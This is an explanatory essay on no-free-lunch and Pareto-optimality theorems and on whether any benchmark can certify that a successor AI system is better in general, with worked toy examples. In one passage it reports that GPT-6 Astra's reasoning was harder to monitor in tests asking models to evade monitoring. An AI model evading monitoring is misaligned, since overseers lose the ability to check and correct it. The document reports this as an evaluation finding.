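# No-free-lunch arguments and whether any benchmark can certify general improvement

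## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A no-free-lunch argument is a mathematical argument that no method of solving problems beats its rivals on every possible problem. The name comes from theorems about search and machine learning, in which all methods have the same average performance over all possible problems. In artificial intelligence, people often conclude that a new system is better in general because it outscores the old one on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. If these arguments are sound, no benchmark could guarantee that conclusion, whatever its tasks are about.

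OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 is a recent example of the inference. Sol is a language model for everyday work that follows GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Sol and a larger related model "deliver better results on demanding tasks". It also called Sol smarter than GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published independent scores in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. It scored three points lower on the firm's Coding Agent Index, mainly because of a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, where it more often left out key facts.

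That loss is easy to spot because somebody measured it. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and printed a long table of scores. Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every row that has a figure for both, but the margins vary widely. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported. On an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

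Even Astra's win on every row of the benchmark table doesn't show that it is better at everything. OpenAI also reported, in the text but not in the table, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring. A row for that result would have shown Astra doing worse. Most rows are also averages over many items, so Astra could score higher on a row and still fail some items that GPT-5.6 Sol got right. Whether any successor could match or beat its predecessor on every task depends on what counts as a task and on what "better in general" means.

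### Tasks, policies and benchmarks

A *task* is a situation together with a rule that scores what a system does in it. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) represents a task as a process that responds to the system's actions, paired with a function that turns the complete record of an episode into a number. Booking a flight becomes a task in this sense only once someone decides whether a low price or a short journey earns the points. Those two scoring rules would make two different tasks out of the same situation.

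An *environment* is a task carried out over time. In the standard formal setting, used in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the system chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The *history* is the record of everything so far. The environment includes the scoring rule here because it produces the reward, whereas Majumdar keeps the two separate. This difference doesn't affect anything below.

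A *policy* is a complete rule for what a system does after every possible history, including histories that will never occur. The policy of a chess program that always opens with the king's pawn still specifies moves for positions that arise only after it has opened with the queen's pawn. Leike and Hutter call a history consistent with a policy if each action in it is the one the policy would have chosen. A situation is *reachable* for a system if some history consistent with its policy leads there in some environment. The score of policy π on task t, written V(π, t), is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

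A *benchmark* is a fixed, finite set of tasks with a scoring rule that yields a number for each system. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly defines benchmarks as curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics chosen in advance. The scoring rule usually relies on an answer key. According to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), almost every benchmark for AI agents checks each run against a reference solution, an expected end state or tests derived from the author's own solution, and marks it pass or fail.

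The *predecessor* is the system now in use, and the *successor* is the changed system proposed to replace it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat both as programs and call the successor a strict improvement if its true score is higher than the predecessor's. They allow for a true score that no program could compute. They don't specify what the score measures, and most of the disagreement about general improvement is over that question.

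A result *certifies* a claim if it guarantees that the claim is true, either outright or with a stated probability of error. A benchmark result can be good evidence that a successor is better, even good enough to act on, without certifying that it is.

### Four things "better in general" can mean

On the strictest reading, general improvement means *dominance*, where the successor scores at least as well as the predecessor on every task in a stated class and better on at least one. In symbols, V(new, t) ≥ V(old, t) for every task t in the class, with strict inequality for at least one. If the successor scores worse on even one task, dominance fails, no matter how many other tasks it does better on or by how much.

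On a weaker reading, general improvement means a higher *unweighted average* score across all tasks, with each task counted equally. This works for a finite class. Infinitely many tasks can't all have the same positive probability, because the probabilities wouldn't sum to one, so "the average over everything" is meaningless without further definition.

One can instead ask for a higher average under a stated *task distribution*, which assigns a probability to each task. If μ(t) is the probability of task t, this average is the sum of μ(t) × V(π, t) over all tasks. Tasks that matter more or come up more often can then count for more.

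One can also compare the two by counting wins. The successor *wins on most tasks* if it beats the predecessor on more tasks than it loses, regardless of the size of each win.

A successor can be an improvement on some of these readings and not on others. Suppose the predecessor scores 50 on each of three tasks, and the successor scores 55, 55 and 20. The successor wins on most tasks but does not dominate, and its unweighted average is lower, about 43 against 50. Yet if the first two tasks each make up 45% of the work and the third 10%, its weighted average is 51.5, and it is the better system for that work. A successor that dominates over a finite class of tasks also has a higher unweighted average and wins on more tasks than it loses. Its weighted average is higher too, unless the distribution gives no weight to the tasks where it is ahead.

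Announcements of new models seldom make clear which of these is meant. An index built from several tests is a weighted average, and someone chose the tests and the weights. This problem is older than language models. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) calls the weighting of performance in different areas a fundamental problem in human intelligence testing. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality across tasks instead of intelligence. That seems clearer, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

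Majumdar draws a more radical conclusion, that strong claims of generality are "not false but undefined" until someone specifies the tasks, the distribution, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. This goes a little too far for comparisons between two systems. Dominance needs a class of tasks and a way of scoring them, but no distribution, so "the successor dominates over all tasks" is a definite statement, though it may never be true.

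### The argument from dominance

The central argument runs as follows.

1. A successor is a general improvement only if it dominates its predecessor over all tasks.
2. Every way of scoring behaviour counts as a task.
3. The successor behaves differently from the predecessor in at least one reachable situation.
4. So some task favours the predecessor.
5. So a benchmark that certified the successor as a general improvement would certify a falsehood.

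The argument concludes with the *nonexistence thesis*, that improvement over all tasks does not exist, so a benchmark has nothing to certify. Step 4 takes the situation in which the two systems differ and rewards whatever the predecessor does there. Leike and Hutter proved a related formal result, that no policy dominates any other in the class of all computable environments.

Premise 3 includes the word "reachable" to exclude cases like the chess positions that never come up. Two policies that differ only in replies they will never have to make get the same score on every task. The premise is very safe for any real update, because an update that never changed the system's behavior would have little point.

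The argument therefore depends on premises 1 and 2, and both are choices about how to use words. Someone who uses "better in general" to mean a higher average under a particular distribution rejects premise 1, so the argument does not apply to their claim. Premise 2 admits tasks that nobody would set, such as one that awards points for leaving key facts out of an answer. GPT-6.2 Sol's 14-point drop might well become a gain on that task, but most people would not count that against GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, the monitoring result for GPT-6 Astra shows why we can't simply dismiss the premise. Legible reasoning was missing from the table, yet people want it from a model. A defender of general improvement has to find a principled way to include tasks that test for legible reasoning while excluding those that reward leaving out key facts.

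The argument does not use averages, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems about search and learning, which concern ties in average performance and need assumptions about how to weight the problems.

### The limits of a finite test

Suppose premise 1 or 2 fails, so that people agree on a sensible class of tasks or on a distribution, and the successor really is better in the agreed sense. The remaining difficulty is a separate claim, the *finite-test thesis*: even when an improvement is well defined, a finite test does not settle results outside the test.

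If the nonexistence thesis holds, a benchmark's certificate of general improvement is false, whereas if only the finite-test thesis holds, the certificate may be true but the test results do not guarantee it. One can accept either thesis and reject the other. The finite-test thesis assumes that results on the tested tasks do not settle results on the untested ones. Knowing how the tasks are related, or how they were sampled, could weaken that assumption.

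The worry goes beyond bad luck in the choice of tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) points out that a search procedure with a large budget and a fixed evaluation set can find candidates that raise the measured score but do not improve performance on tasks outside the set, or even reduce it. Moser and colleagues construct an example with no adversary, in which each program in a chain solves more tasks within a time limit than the one before it, but fewer if run to the end.

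A higher score can also be genuine and still leave unclear what has improved. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a coding agent that solves more benchmark problems after an update. The update may have made old solutions easier to find, made optional help standard, or made it possible to solve problems that the old set-up never could. To separate the first possibility from the last, Lu compares two procedures for repairing small logic programs. One tried candidate repairs blindly, and the other used the inputs on which earlier candidates had failed. In the largest setting, the blind procedure called the checker 1,094 times on average before it succeeded, and the guided one about 10 times. Both solved the same 2,187 problems when allowed to finish, so the guidance improved the search without making any additional problem solvable. But the guided procedure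 never needed more than 35 calls, so a benchmark that stopped every attempt at 35 would have given it full marks and the blind one almost none.

### What "domain-general" means

Much criticism of benchmarks is about problems with particular tests or kinds of system. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* lists several such problems, including training data that may overlap with the test questions and neural networks that learn spurious correlations instead of the intended task. Better practice could reduce these problems. For example, a test author can write new questions and keep them secret.

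The arguments here are *domain-general*, meaning that they use no facts about a particular field. The argument from dominance requires situations, more than one possible behaviour, and rules that assign scores. It applies equally to chess and medical diagnosis, and even to a perfectly clean, secret, well-written benchmark. Because it is so general, the argument does not show how many tasks favour the predecessor, how badly the successor does on them, or whether anyone will ever encounter one.

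### A toy world with eight tasks

A small example with three yes-or-no questions makes it possible to check claims of this kind by hand. The content of the questions does not matter, and leaving it out keeps facts about any subject from affecting the argument. An answer key gives the correct answer to each question. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible keys, with Y for yes and N for no: YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY and NNN.

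Each key is one task. Every task has the same three questions and gives one point for each answer that matches its key, so scores run from 0 to 3. The eight keys make up the class of all tasks in this world. A benchmark is any fixed selection of one or more keys, and a task distribution assigns a probability to each of the eight.

A system gets no feedback between questions, so its policy is a list of three answers. The predecessor's list is yes, yes, no, and the successor's is yes, yes, yes.

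## Any successor that behaves differently loses on some task

In the toy world, the two systems differ only on question three, so the successor does better when the answer key has yes for that question and worse when it has no.

| Answer key | Predecessor (YYN) | Successor (YYY) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 2 | 3 | Successor |
| YYN | 3 | 2 | Predecessor |
| YNY | 1 | 2 | Successor |
| YNN | 2 | 1 | Predecessor |
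| NYY | 1 | 2 | Successor |
| NYN | 2 | 1 | Predecessor |
| NNY | 0 | 1 | Successor |
| NNN | 1 | 0 | Predecessor |

Each system wins on four keys, always by one point, and each averages 1.5 points over all eight. Neither dominates the other.

Suppose a tester scores only questions one and two. Both systems answer these questions identically, so they tie whatever the answer key is. If the tester learns that both correct answers are yes, two keys remain possible, YYY and YYN, and each system wins on one of them. Repeating the test would not help, because the systems differ only on question three, which the test leaves out.

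A benchmark can also produce a clear winner without showing general improvement. On a benchmark made up of the four keys ending in Y, the successor wins on every item and scores 8 points in total to its predecessor's 4, but it loses on each of the four keys outside the benchmark. If nobody counts those other four keys as tasks, however, the successor does dominate.

A successor that changes more of the answers still loses on some key. The predecessor gets full marks on the key that matches its own answers, and any successor with different answers gets fewer. Changing more answers can also produce ties, however. A successor that answered yes, no, yes would differ from the predecessor on two questions, and it would win on two keys, lose on two and tie on four.

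### The theorem for all computable environments

Leike and Hutter proved that the same thing happens in environments where, unlike in the toy world, what a system does can affect what it sees next. They call a policy *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy dominates it in that class. They showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments (roughly, those a computer program can simulate) and in any larger class.

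*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) considered a policy that maximises a weighted average of its scores across a class of environments, with positive weight on each. Hutter proved that this policy is Pareto optimal, because a rival that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a weighted average above the maximum. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. It still is, but the later theorem shows that every other policy meets the condition too, so it does not set this policy apart.

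Leike and Hutter start their proof by supposing that some successor dominates its predecessor. The successor must then score strictly higher in at least one environment. It can't do that by always acting as the predecessor would, so there is a history that both policies can reach and after which they choose different actions, at step k.

A new environment replays the observations and rewards from that history for the first k − 1 steps. Both policies act alike during these steps, so they reach step k with the same record. Every reward from then on is 1 if the system takes the predecessor's action at step k, and 0 if it takes any other action.

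The rewards before step k are the same for both systems, so they cancel. The predecessor's lead is therefore the total weight of all rewards from step k onwards, which is positive. Since the successor scores lower in this environment, it does not dominate the predecessor. Leike and Hutter call environments of this kind "buddy environments" because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. The successor also has buddy environments, since it would score higher than the predecessor in one that rewarded its action at step k instead.

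The size of the loss depends on when the two policies first differ. Suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, and scores run from 0 to 1. If the policies differ at the first step, the predecessor scores 1 and the successor 0. If they first differ at step 11, the gap is about 0.35, and at step 51 it is about 0.005. A lemma in the same paper shows that no environment can produce larger gaps between policies that first differ at those steps.

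A program can run the new environment by storing one finite history and one action, even if no program could compute the predecessor's whole policy. Leike and Hutter also point out that the environment needs only finitely many states, some of which the system cannot tell apart. So restricting the class to finite worlds of this kind would not make dominance possible.

Many real systems, including most language models, choose their outputs partly at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the theorem to such policies. The proof uses a history after which the predecessor takes some action with a higher probability than the successor, and a task that rewards that action. The predecessor's lead is the difference between the two probabilities, times the chance of reaching the history, times the weight of the rewards still to come. If the probabilities are 60%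 and 50%, the chance of reaching the history is 20%, and 90% of the weight remains, the lead is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018. Even a slight change in behaviour therefore makes the successor score lower than the predecessor on some task, though perhaps not by much.

The theorem also covers systems that learn from their rewards. A learner in the buddy environment may notice after step k that it is receiving no reward, but by then no action can change that. Learners can dominate other systems only over narrower classes of environments without such traps.

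### When only the goal can change

A buddy environment is a strange world, in which everything depends on one move. The result still holds if the world works in one fixed way and only the goals vary, and the proof is shorter.

The standard model is a *finite Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states and actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. It also has a rule for choosing the starting state, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which sets how much each reward counts relative to the one before. The *dynamics* are everything except the reward.

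Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, keep the dynamics fixed and vary the reward. They describe each policy π by its *discounted visit counts*. The count F(π, s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If R(s, a) is the reward for that pair, the value of the policy is

V(π, R) = the sum of R(s, a) × F(π, s, a) over all states and actions.

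*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this splits the calculation into two steps. The first, from policy to visit counts, doesn't involve the reward. The second, from visit counts to value, is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles the value, and reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the value.

Now subtract the successor's visit counts from the predecessor's:

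D(s, a) = F(old, s, a) − F(new, s, a).

This gives one number for each pair of state and action, so D can serve as a reward function. It is positive for pairs the predecessor visits more often and negative for pairs the successor visits more often. With D as the reward, the predecessor's lead is the sum of D(s, a)² over all pairs. That sum is positive unless every term is zero, so the predecessor wins whenever the visit counts differ. With −D as the reward, the successor wins by the same margin. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same construction to prove a result about planning with an inaccurate world model. Rescaling D or −D to lie between 0 and 1 removes the negative rewards without changing the winner, because every policy's visit counts add up to the same total.

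In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose the predecessor cleans only the attic, and the successor cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. With 1 marking a cleaned room, their counts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so D is (1, −1, −1). With D as the reward, the predecessor scores 1 and the successor scores −2, so the predecessor leads by 3.

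Few people would set a task that deducts points for a clean kitchen. But the predecessor also wins if a clean attic is worth 1 point and the other rooms nothing, and an owner whose guests will sleep in the attic might choose that scoring. The derivation guarantees that the successor loses on some task. That task may be perverse, but the successor may also lose on similar, ordinary tasks.

The loss can also be total. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers one policy that always takes action A and another that always takes action B. If only action A earns a point, the first policy collects 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and the second collects none. If only action B earns a point, the scores swap.

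In all these cases someone picks the losing task after seeing both systems, which can look like cheating. Skalse and colleagues proved a result for tasks chosen in advance. Take two reward functions, say a benchmark's score and some other task that people care about, and consider all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. The two reward functions will always rank some pair of these policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So for almost any benchmark and any other task, some possible update raises the benchmark score and makes the system worse at the task.

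That doesn't show that any particular update is of this kind. Skalse and colleagues also found that, for a finite list of candidate policies, there is a non-constant reward function that isn't equivalent to the benchmark's but never reverses the benchmark's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the candidates' visit counts, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line, a condition the original statement left out.

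### How often each system wins

With an extra assumption, linearity also gives an exact figure for how common losing tasks are.

If the successor wins by some margin under a reward function R, the predecessor wins by the same margin under −R. If the task distribution makes every reward function as likely as its negative, the two systems are therefore equally likely to win, each with probability (1 − p)/2, where p is the probability of a tie.

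The two systems tie only when the sum of R(s, a) × D(s, a) is exactly zero. If their visit counts differ and each reward is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, a tie has probability zero and each system wins with probability one half.

In the toy world, the counterpart of a negative reward is a key with every answer reversed, which turns a score of 2 into a score of 1. Giving all eight keys the same probability makes each key as likely as its reverse. The original successor never ties with its predecessor, and each system wins on half the keys. The successor that changes two answers ties on half the keys, and each system wins on a quarter. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) applies the same idea to environments in general, pairing each with a "dual" in which every reward r becomes −r.

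This assumption is much stronger than anything in the earlier proofs, which needed only one losing task to exist. The negative of a task that rewards getting a patient to hospital quickly is one that rewards delay. Anyone who thinks the first task is more likely to come up than the second rejects the assumption, and without it the figure of one half doesn't follow.

The result also applies only to policies that ignore the reward. The policies in Skalse and colleagues' model don't observe their rewards, so they act the same way under R and −R. A system that sees its rewards can act differently under the two. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) makes a related distinction. If a weighted average over environments treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, every agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero on it, but agents that respond to rewards need not.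 The one-half result is therefore no evidence against a successor that is better at working out what a task rewards.

### Differences that do not affect the score

The earlier proofs need fewer assumptions, but they don't apply to every difference between two systems. If two policies differ only in states that neither visits, D is zero everywhere, so the difference doesn't affect any score. The chess program's unused replies are an example.

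The difference must also occur while rewards still count. Leike and Hutter allow for systems with a finite lifetime, after which rewards have no weight, so their proof requires some weight to remain at the step where the policies first differ. If every task ends after 100 steps, changing what the system would do at step 101 doesn't affect any score.

Two systems can behave differently and still tie under every reward function of the kind that Skalse and colleagues use. Suppose a world has one state and two actions, left and right. One policy chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step. The other tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever, so it has to remember its first move. The two can be compared because *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) also defines visit counts for policies with memory. Each policy has a 50% chance of going left at every step, so their visit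 counts are equal, and any reward that depends only on the current move gives them the same value.

A task that rewards changing direction at the second step would favour the first policy, and one that rewards repeating the first move would favour the second. Leike and Hutter's environments can include both tasks because their rewards may depend on the whole history. Whether a difference in behaviour can affect the score therefore depends on what the scoring rules may take as input.

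### The same answers at a lower cost

Some updates change no answers, as when a programmer rewrites a program to run ten times faster with the same output for every input. Moser and colleagues call a score *extensional* if it depends only on the function a program computes and not on how the program is written. Under an extensional score, the old and new programs tie on every task. Dominance requires being strictly better on at least one task, so the faster program is not a general improvement in that sense, even though it could cut a company's computing bill by 90%.

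However, scores can account for the resources a program uses. Majumdar allows a performance measure to include penalties, such as one for each use of an outside tool. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that a revision can either raise performance or reduce the budget needed to meet a fixed target. Moser and colleagues also define a score that counts a success only if the program finishes within a set number of steps. This score separates a fast program from a slow one that gives the same answers.

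With time limits, a successor in the toy world can dominate its predecessor. Suppose both answer yes, yes, no, but the successor gives all three answers within one second, while the predecessor needs ten seconds before it gives any. The tasks combine each of the eight keys with every possible deadline, and only correct answers that arrive in time earn points. The successor never scores lower. With a five-second deadline, it wins on seven keys and ties on the eighth, NNY, because all its answers are wrong there.

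Premise 2 of the argument from dominance, that every way of scoring behaviour counts as a task, would undo this result. If the speed of an answer is part of the behaviour, some task rewards slowness, and the faster successor loses on it. The successor dominates only if tasks may reward speed but never slowness. This restricts what counts as a task, though it is probably one of the easiest restrictions to accept.

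### Whether the theorem proves too much

Suppose the predecessor is a calculator that wrongly answers 5 to 2 + 2, and the successor is the same calculator with the fault repaired. The successor loses on a task that rewards the answer 5, so the repair is not a general improvement according to the argument from dominance. The same reasoning applies to a predecessor that does nothing and, with Leike's extension, to one that acts at random. The argument seems to prove too much, because it rules out a repair as a general improvement just as it rules out a new fault.

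The mathematics is sound, so the problem must be the use of Pareto optimality as a standard. Leike and Hutter concluded this too, titling their theorem "Pareto Optimality is Trivial", and Leike later wrote that the result disqualifies Pareto optimality as a useful notion of optimality for general environments. Because every policy is undominated, being undominated is no reason to keep the predecessor, and a successor shouldn't be rejected for failing to dominate over all tasks, since none can.

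Majumdar makes a similar point about worst-case guarantees, which require a system to reach some minimum score on every task in a class. Adding one adversarial task to the class can lower that minimum, however well the system does on the other tasks. Majumdar argues that such guarantees are unattainable or vacuous unless the class has some structure.

This reply to the objection seems right, but it removes most of the argument's force against benchmarks. The argument rules out certifying any update as a general improvement, whether the update is reckless or just repairs a calculator. But someone who calls the repaired calculator better doesn't mean that it would do better on a task that rewards wrong answers.

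The theorem still refutes the claim that a successor with different behaviour is better at everything. It is then useful to ask where the successor is worse and whether anyone minds. Nobody minds in the calculator's case, but the owner of the robot that stopped cleaning the attic might. Hutter had already noted in 2002 that a large gain in many environments may be desirable even if it comes with a small loss in a few others. Deciding which gains justify which losses means giving some environments more weight than others, and dominance was appealing partly because it seemed to make such choices unnecessary.

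## Averaging over every possible search problem

The simplest way to weigh gains against losses is to count every task equally. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that, with this weighting, all algorithms perform equally well on average at search problems, in which a system looks for a good option among many. This is a stronger result than showing that an algorithm loses on at least one task, because it means the algorithm's losses exactly cancel its gains.

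### The theorem and its proof

A search problem consists of a finite set of points, X, and a function f that gives each point a value from a finite set, Y. The points might be delivery routes and the values their lengths. If |X| and |Y| are the numbers of points and values, there are |Y|^|X| such functions, and each is a separate problem.

An algorithm checks one point at a time and learns the value of f there. It chooses each point using the points and values it has seen so far, has no other information about f, and never checks a point twice. Its score depends only on the sequence of values it has seen. For example, the score could be the lowest value found or the number of checks before the first good value.

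Let P(y | f, m, A) be the probability that algorithm A sees exactly the sequence of values y in its first m checks of f. The theorem states that, for any two algorithms A and B, any m and any y,

the sum of P(y | f, m, A) over all f = the sum of P(y | f, m, B) over all f.

Since the score depends only on the sequence, both algorithms get each possible score equally often, and their averages are equal.

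For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the proof works by counting the functions f that produce y. The algorithm always starts at the same point, because its first choice has no earlier values to depend on, so f must give that point the first value in y. This value determines which point the algorithm checks next, and f must give that point the second value in y. After m checks, the values of m different points are fixed and the other |X| − m are free. Each free point can have any of |Y| values, so exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce y, whatever the algorithm. An algorithm that makes random choices is a random mixture of algorithms that don't, so the tie holds for it too.

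Suppose three points, a, b and c, each have a value of 0 or 1, and an algorithm succeeds if it finds a 1 within two checks. The predecessor checks a and then b. The successor checks a, then b if a is 1 or c if a is 0. Each function is written as its values at a, b and c, so 010 is the function with a 1 only at b.

| Values seen | Functions, for the predecessor | Functions, for the successor | Success |
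|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000, 010 | No |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 001, 011 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100, 101 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 110, 111 | Yes |

Each sequence comes from 2^(3 − 2) = 2 functions. Each algorithm succeeds on six of the eight functions, but only the predecessor succeeds on 010 and only the successor succeeds on 001.

The successor gains nothing by reacting to what it sees because, over all possible functions, the values at points already checked carry no information about the rest. Hill climbing, which moves to better neighbouring points, relies on good points lying close together. Functions on which it helps are balanced by functions on which it hurts, so Wolpert and Macready conclude that hill climbing is no better on average than hill descending at finding the highest value.

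Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, report that if n of the |X| points in a search space are good, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) checks to find one, averaged over all the ways of placing the good points. With one good point among 99, the average is 50 checks.

### What the theorem implies about benchmarks

Wolpert and Macready themselves applied their result to benchmarks. They called comparisons of algorithms on a few sample problems "of limited utility", because these comparisons show how an algorithm behaves on those problems but are a poor guide to how it behaves on others.

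The theorem implies that a win on a benchmark comes with a worse average on the remaining problems. If the benchmark contains only the function 001, the successor wins. On the other seven functions, the predecessor succeeds six times and the successor five. But McDermott (2019) points out in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that a worse average doesn't mean a worse score on every problem. Here the two algorithms tie on six of the seven.

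The average loss can also be tiny. With 100 inputs and ten possible values, there are 10^100 functions. If the successor scores 10 points higher on each of 1,000 benchmark problems, it scores 10,000 points lower in total on all the others, or about 10^−96 points lower per problem. The theorem removes the reason to expect a gain outside the benchmark only for someone who gives every function the same weight, and even then it gives no reason to fear a noticeable average loss.

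Wolpert and Macready agree that nobody meets all functions equally often, but they say this alone doesn't show which algorithm to prefer. An algorithm does well on average only if its strengths match the functions that are likely to come up. A designer therefore has to know something about those functions and build that knowledge into the algorithm.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the equal weights as a tool for proving results, not a belief about the world. Wolpert also shows that all algorithms tie when one averages over every possible task distribution. But giving all distributions the same weight makes all functions equally likely again, so this result still depends on equal weights, now applied to distributions instead of functions.

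McDermott argues that standard algorithms may already suit the problems people want to solve, even if nobody has specified what those problems have in common. That is plausible, and success on a benchmark could be evidence for it. But the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the benchmark's problems resemble the other problems people want to solve, which the scores alone don't show.

### Judging a single run

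Wolpert and Macready also propose what they call benchmark measures of performance, which are standards for judging a run on one function, not sets of test tasks. One measure is how well random search would do on the same function, and another is the fraction of all algorithms that would do as well as the run being judged.

These two measures give the same number. Suppose 10 of 100 points are good. Random search has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of them within five checks, and about 42% of all algorithms without random choices find one too. An algorithm that succeeds has therefore done what a large minority of all possible algorithms would have done. Wolpert and Macready remark that it is "hardly a stirring endorsement" of an algorithm if it performs worse than over half of them.

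Another theorem in the paper compares two rules for choosing which of two algorithms to continue with after both have searched the same function for a while. The sensible rule picks the algorithm that has found the better value, and the perverse rule picks the other. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced the same two search records, both rules lead to equally good results in the rest of the search.

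This result holds for every function, so rejecting equal weights on functions doesn't avoid it, but it does give equal weight to all algorithms. An algorithm here is any table that lists a next point for every possible record, and in most such tables the early entries are unrelated to the later ones. A program written for a purpose usually follows one method throughout, so its early results may well be informative.

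### Equal averages without equal wins

Rejecting equal weights answers the claim that the two algorithms have equal averages, but not the claim that the successor loses on some task. Suppose 001 comes up twice as often as each of the other functions in the example. The successor then has the higher average, but it still loses on 010, so it doesn't dominate its predecessor. If two algorithms have equal averages and one is ahead on some function, it must be behind on another, but a loss on one function doesn't make the averages equal.

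Equal averages don't imply equal numbers of wins either. Wolpert and Macready wrote in an earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, that "loosely speaking", if one algorithm outperforms another on some functions, the reverse holds on exactly as many. That is true when the only scores are success and failure. Otherwise, Wolpert later wrote, one has to weight each win by its size.

An example that Wolpert and Macready built for a related purpose shows the difference. Each of three points, a, b and c, has a value of 1, 2 or 3. After checking two points, an algorithm scores 2 if it has seen a 2 and a 3, 0 if it has seen a 1 and a 2, and 1 otherwise. Algorithm A starts at a, then moves to b if it saw a 1 or a 2, and to c if it saw a 3. Algorithm B starts at b, then moves to a if it saw a 1, and to c if it saw a 2. Wolpert and Macready don't specify what B does after a 3, so suppose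 it moves to a.

On the function with values 1, 2 and 3 at a, b and c, A samples 1 and 2 and scores 0, while B samples 2 and 3 and scores 2. A does not beat B by 2 points on any function. Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction*, meaning that one algorithm sometimes wins by a margin that the other never achieves.

Both algorithms average exactly 1 point over all 27 functions. B wins on four functions, once by 2 points and three times by 1. A wins on five, always by 1, and they tie on the other 18. So if "better in general" means winning more often than losing, A is better than B across all possible problems of this kind. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out general improvement in that sense.

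It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Wolpert and Macready proved that such asymmetries disappear if the two algorithms never check any of the same points, but they did not know how common the asymmetries are otherwise. In 2020 Wolpert still listed the question as open and speculated that head-to-head differences might one day justify some widely used methods.

### Which sets of problems produce a tie

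The tie also holds over a smaller set of functions if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in it among the points always gives a function in the set. The set {100, 010, 001} is closed because shuffling only moves the 1. If we remove 001, the set is no longer closed, and the predecessor succeeds on both remaining functions while the successor succeeds on one.

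Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that if all functions in a set have equal weight, all algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This result is known as the *sharpened* no-free-lunch theorem. Igel and Toussaint extended it to unequal weights, showing that the tie holds if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. So 100 may be rarer than 110, but it must be as likely as 010.

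The counting proof still works in a closed set because the values not yet seen can lie on the unchecked points in every possible order. To see why closure is necessary, suppose the set contains a function f but not its shuffled version g. One algorithm checks all points in a fixed order. Another checks them in the correspondingly shuffled order, so it would find the same sequence of values on g that the first finds on f. If that exact sequence scores 1 and any other scores 0, only the first algorithm scores 1 on a function in the set, so their average scores differ.

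This proof also shows that falling outside the theorem guarantees little. If a set isn't closed, at least two algorithms differ on at least one measure, but a given pair may still tie on the measure people care about. For example, the predecessor and the successor both succeed on 100, though the set containing only 100 isn't closed. Igel and Toussaint therefore speak of a possible "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch.

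Closed sets are rare. Two functions are shuffles of each other exactly when they have the same number of points at each value, which sorts all functions into classes. A closed set consists of whole classes. If C is the number of classes, Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, count them as

C = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! × (|Y| − 1)!),

and the fraction of non-empty sets that are closed is

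(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1).

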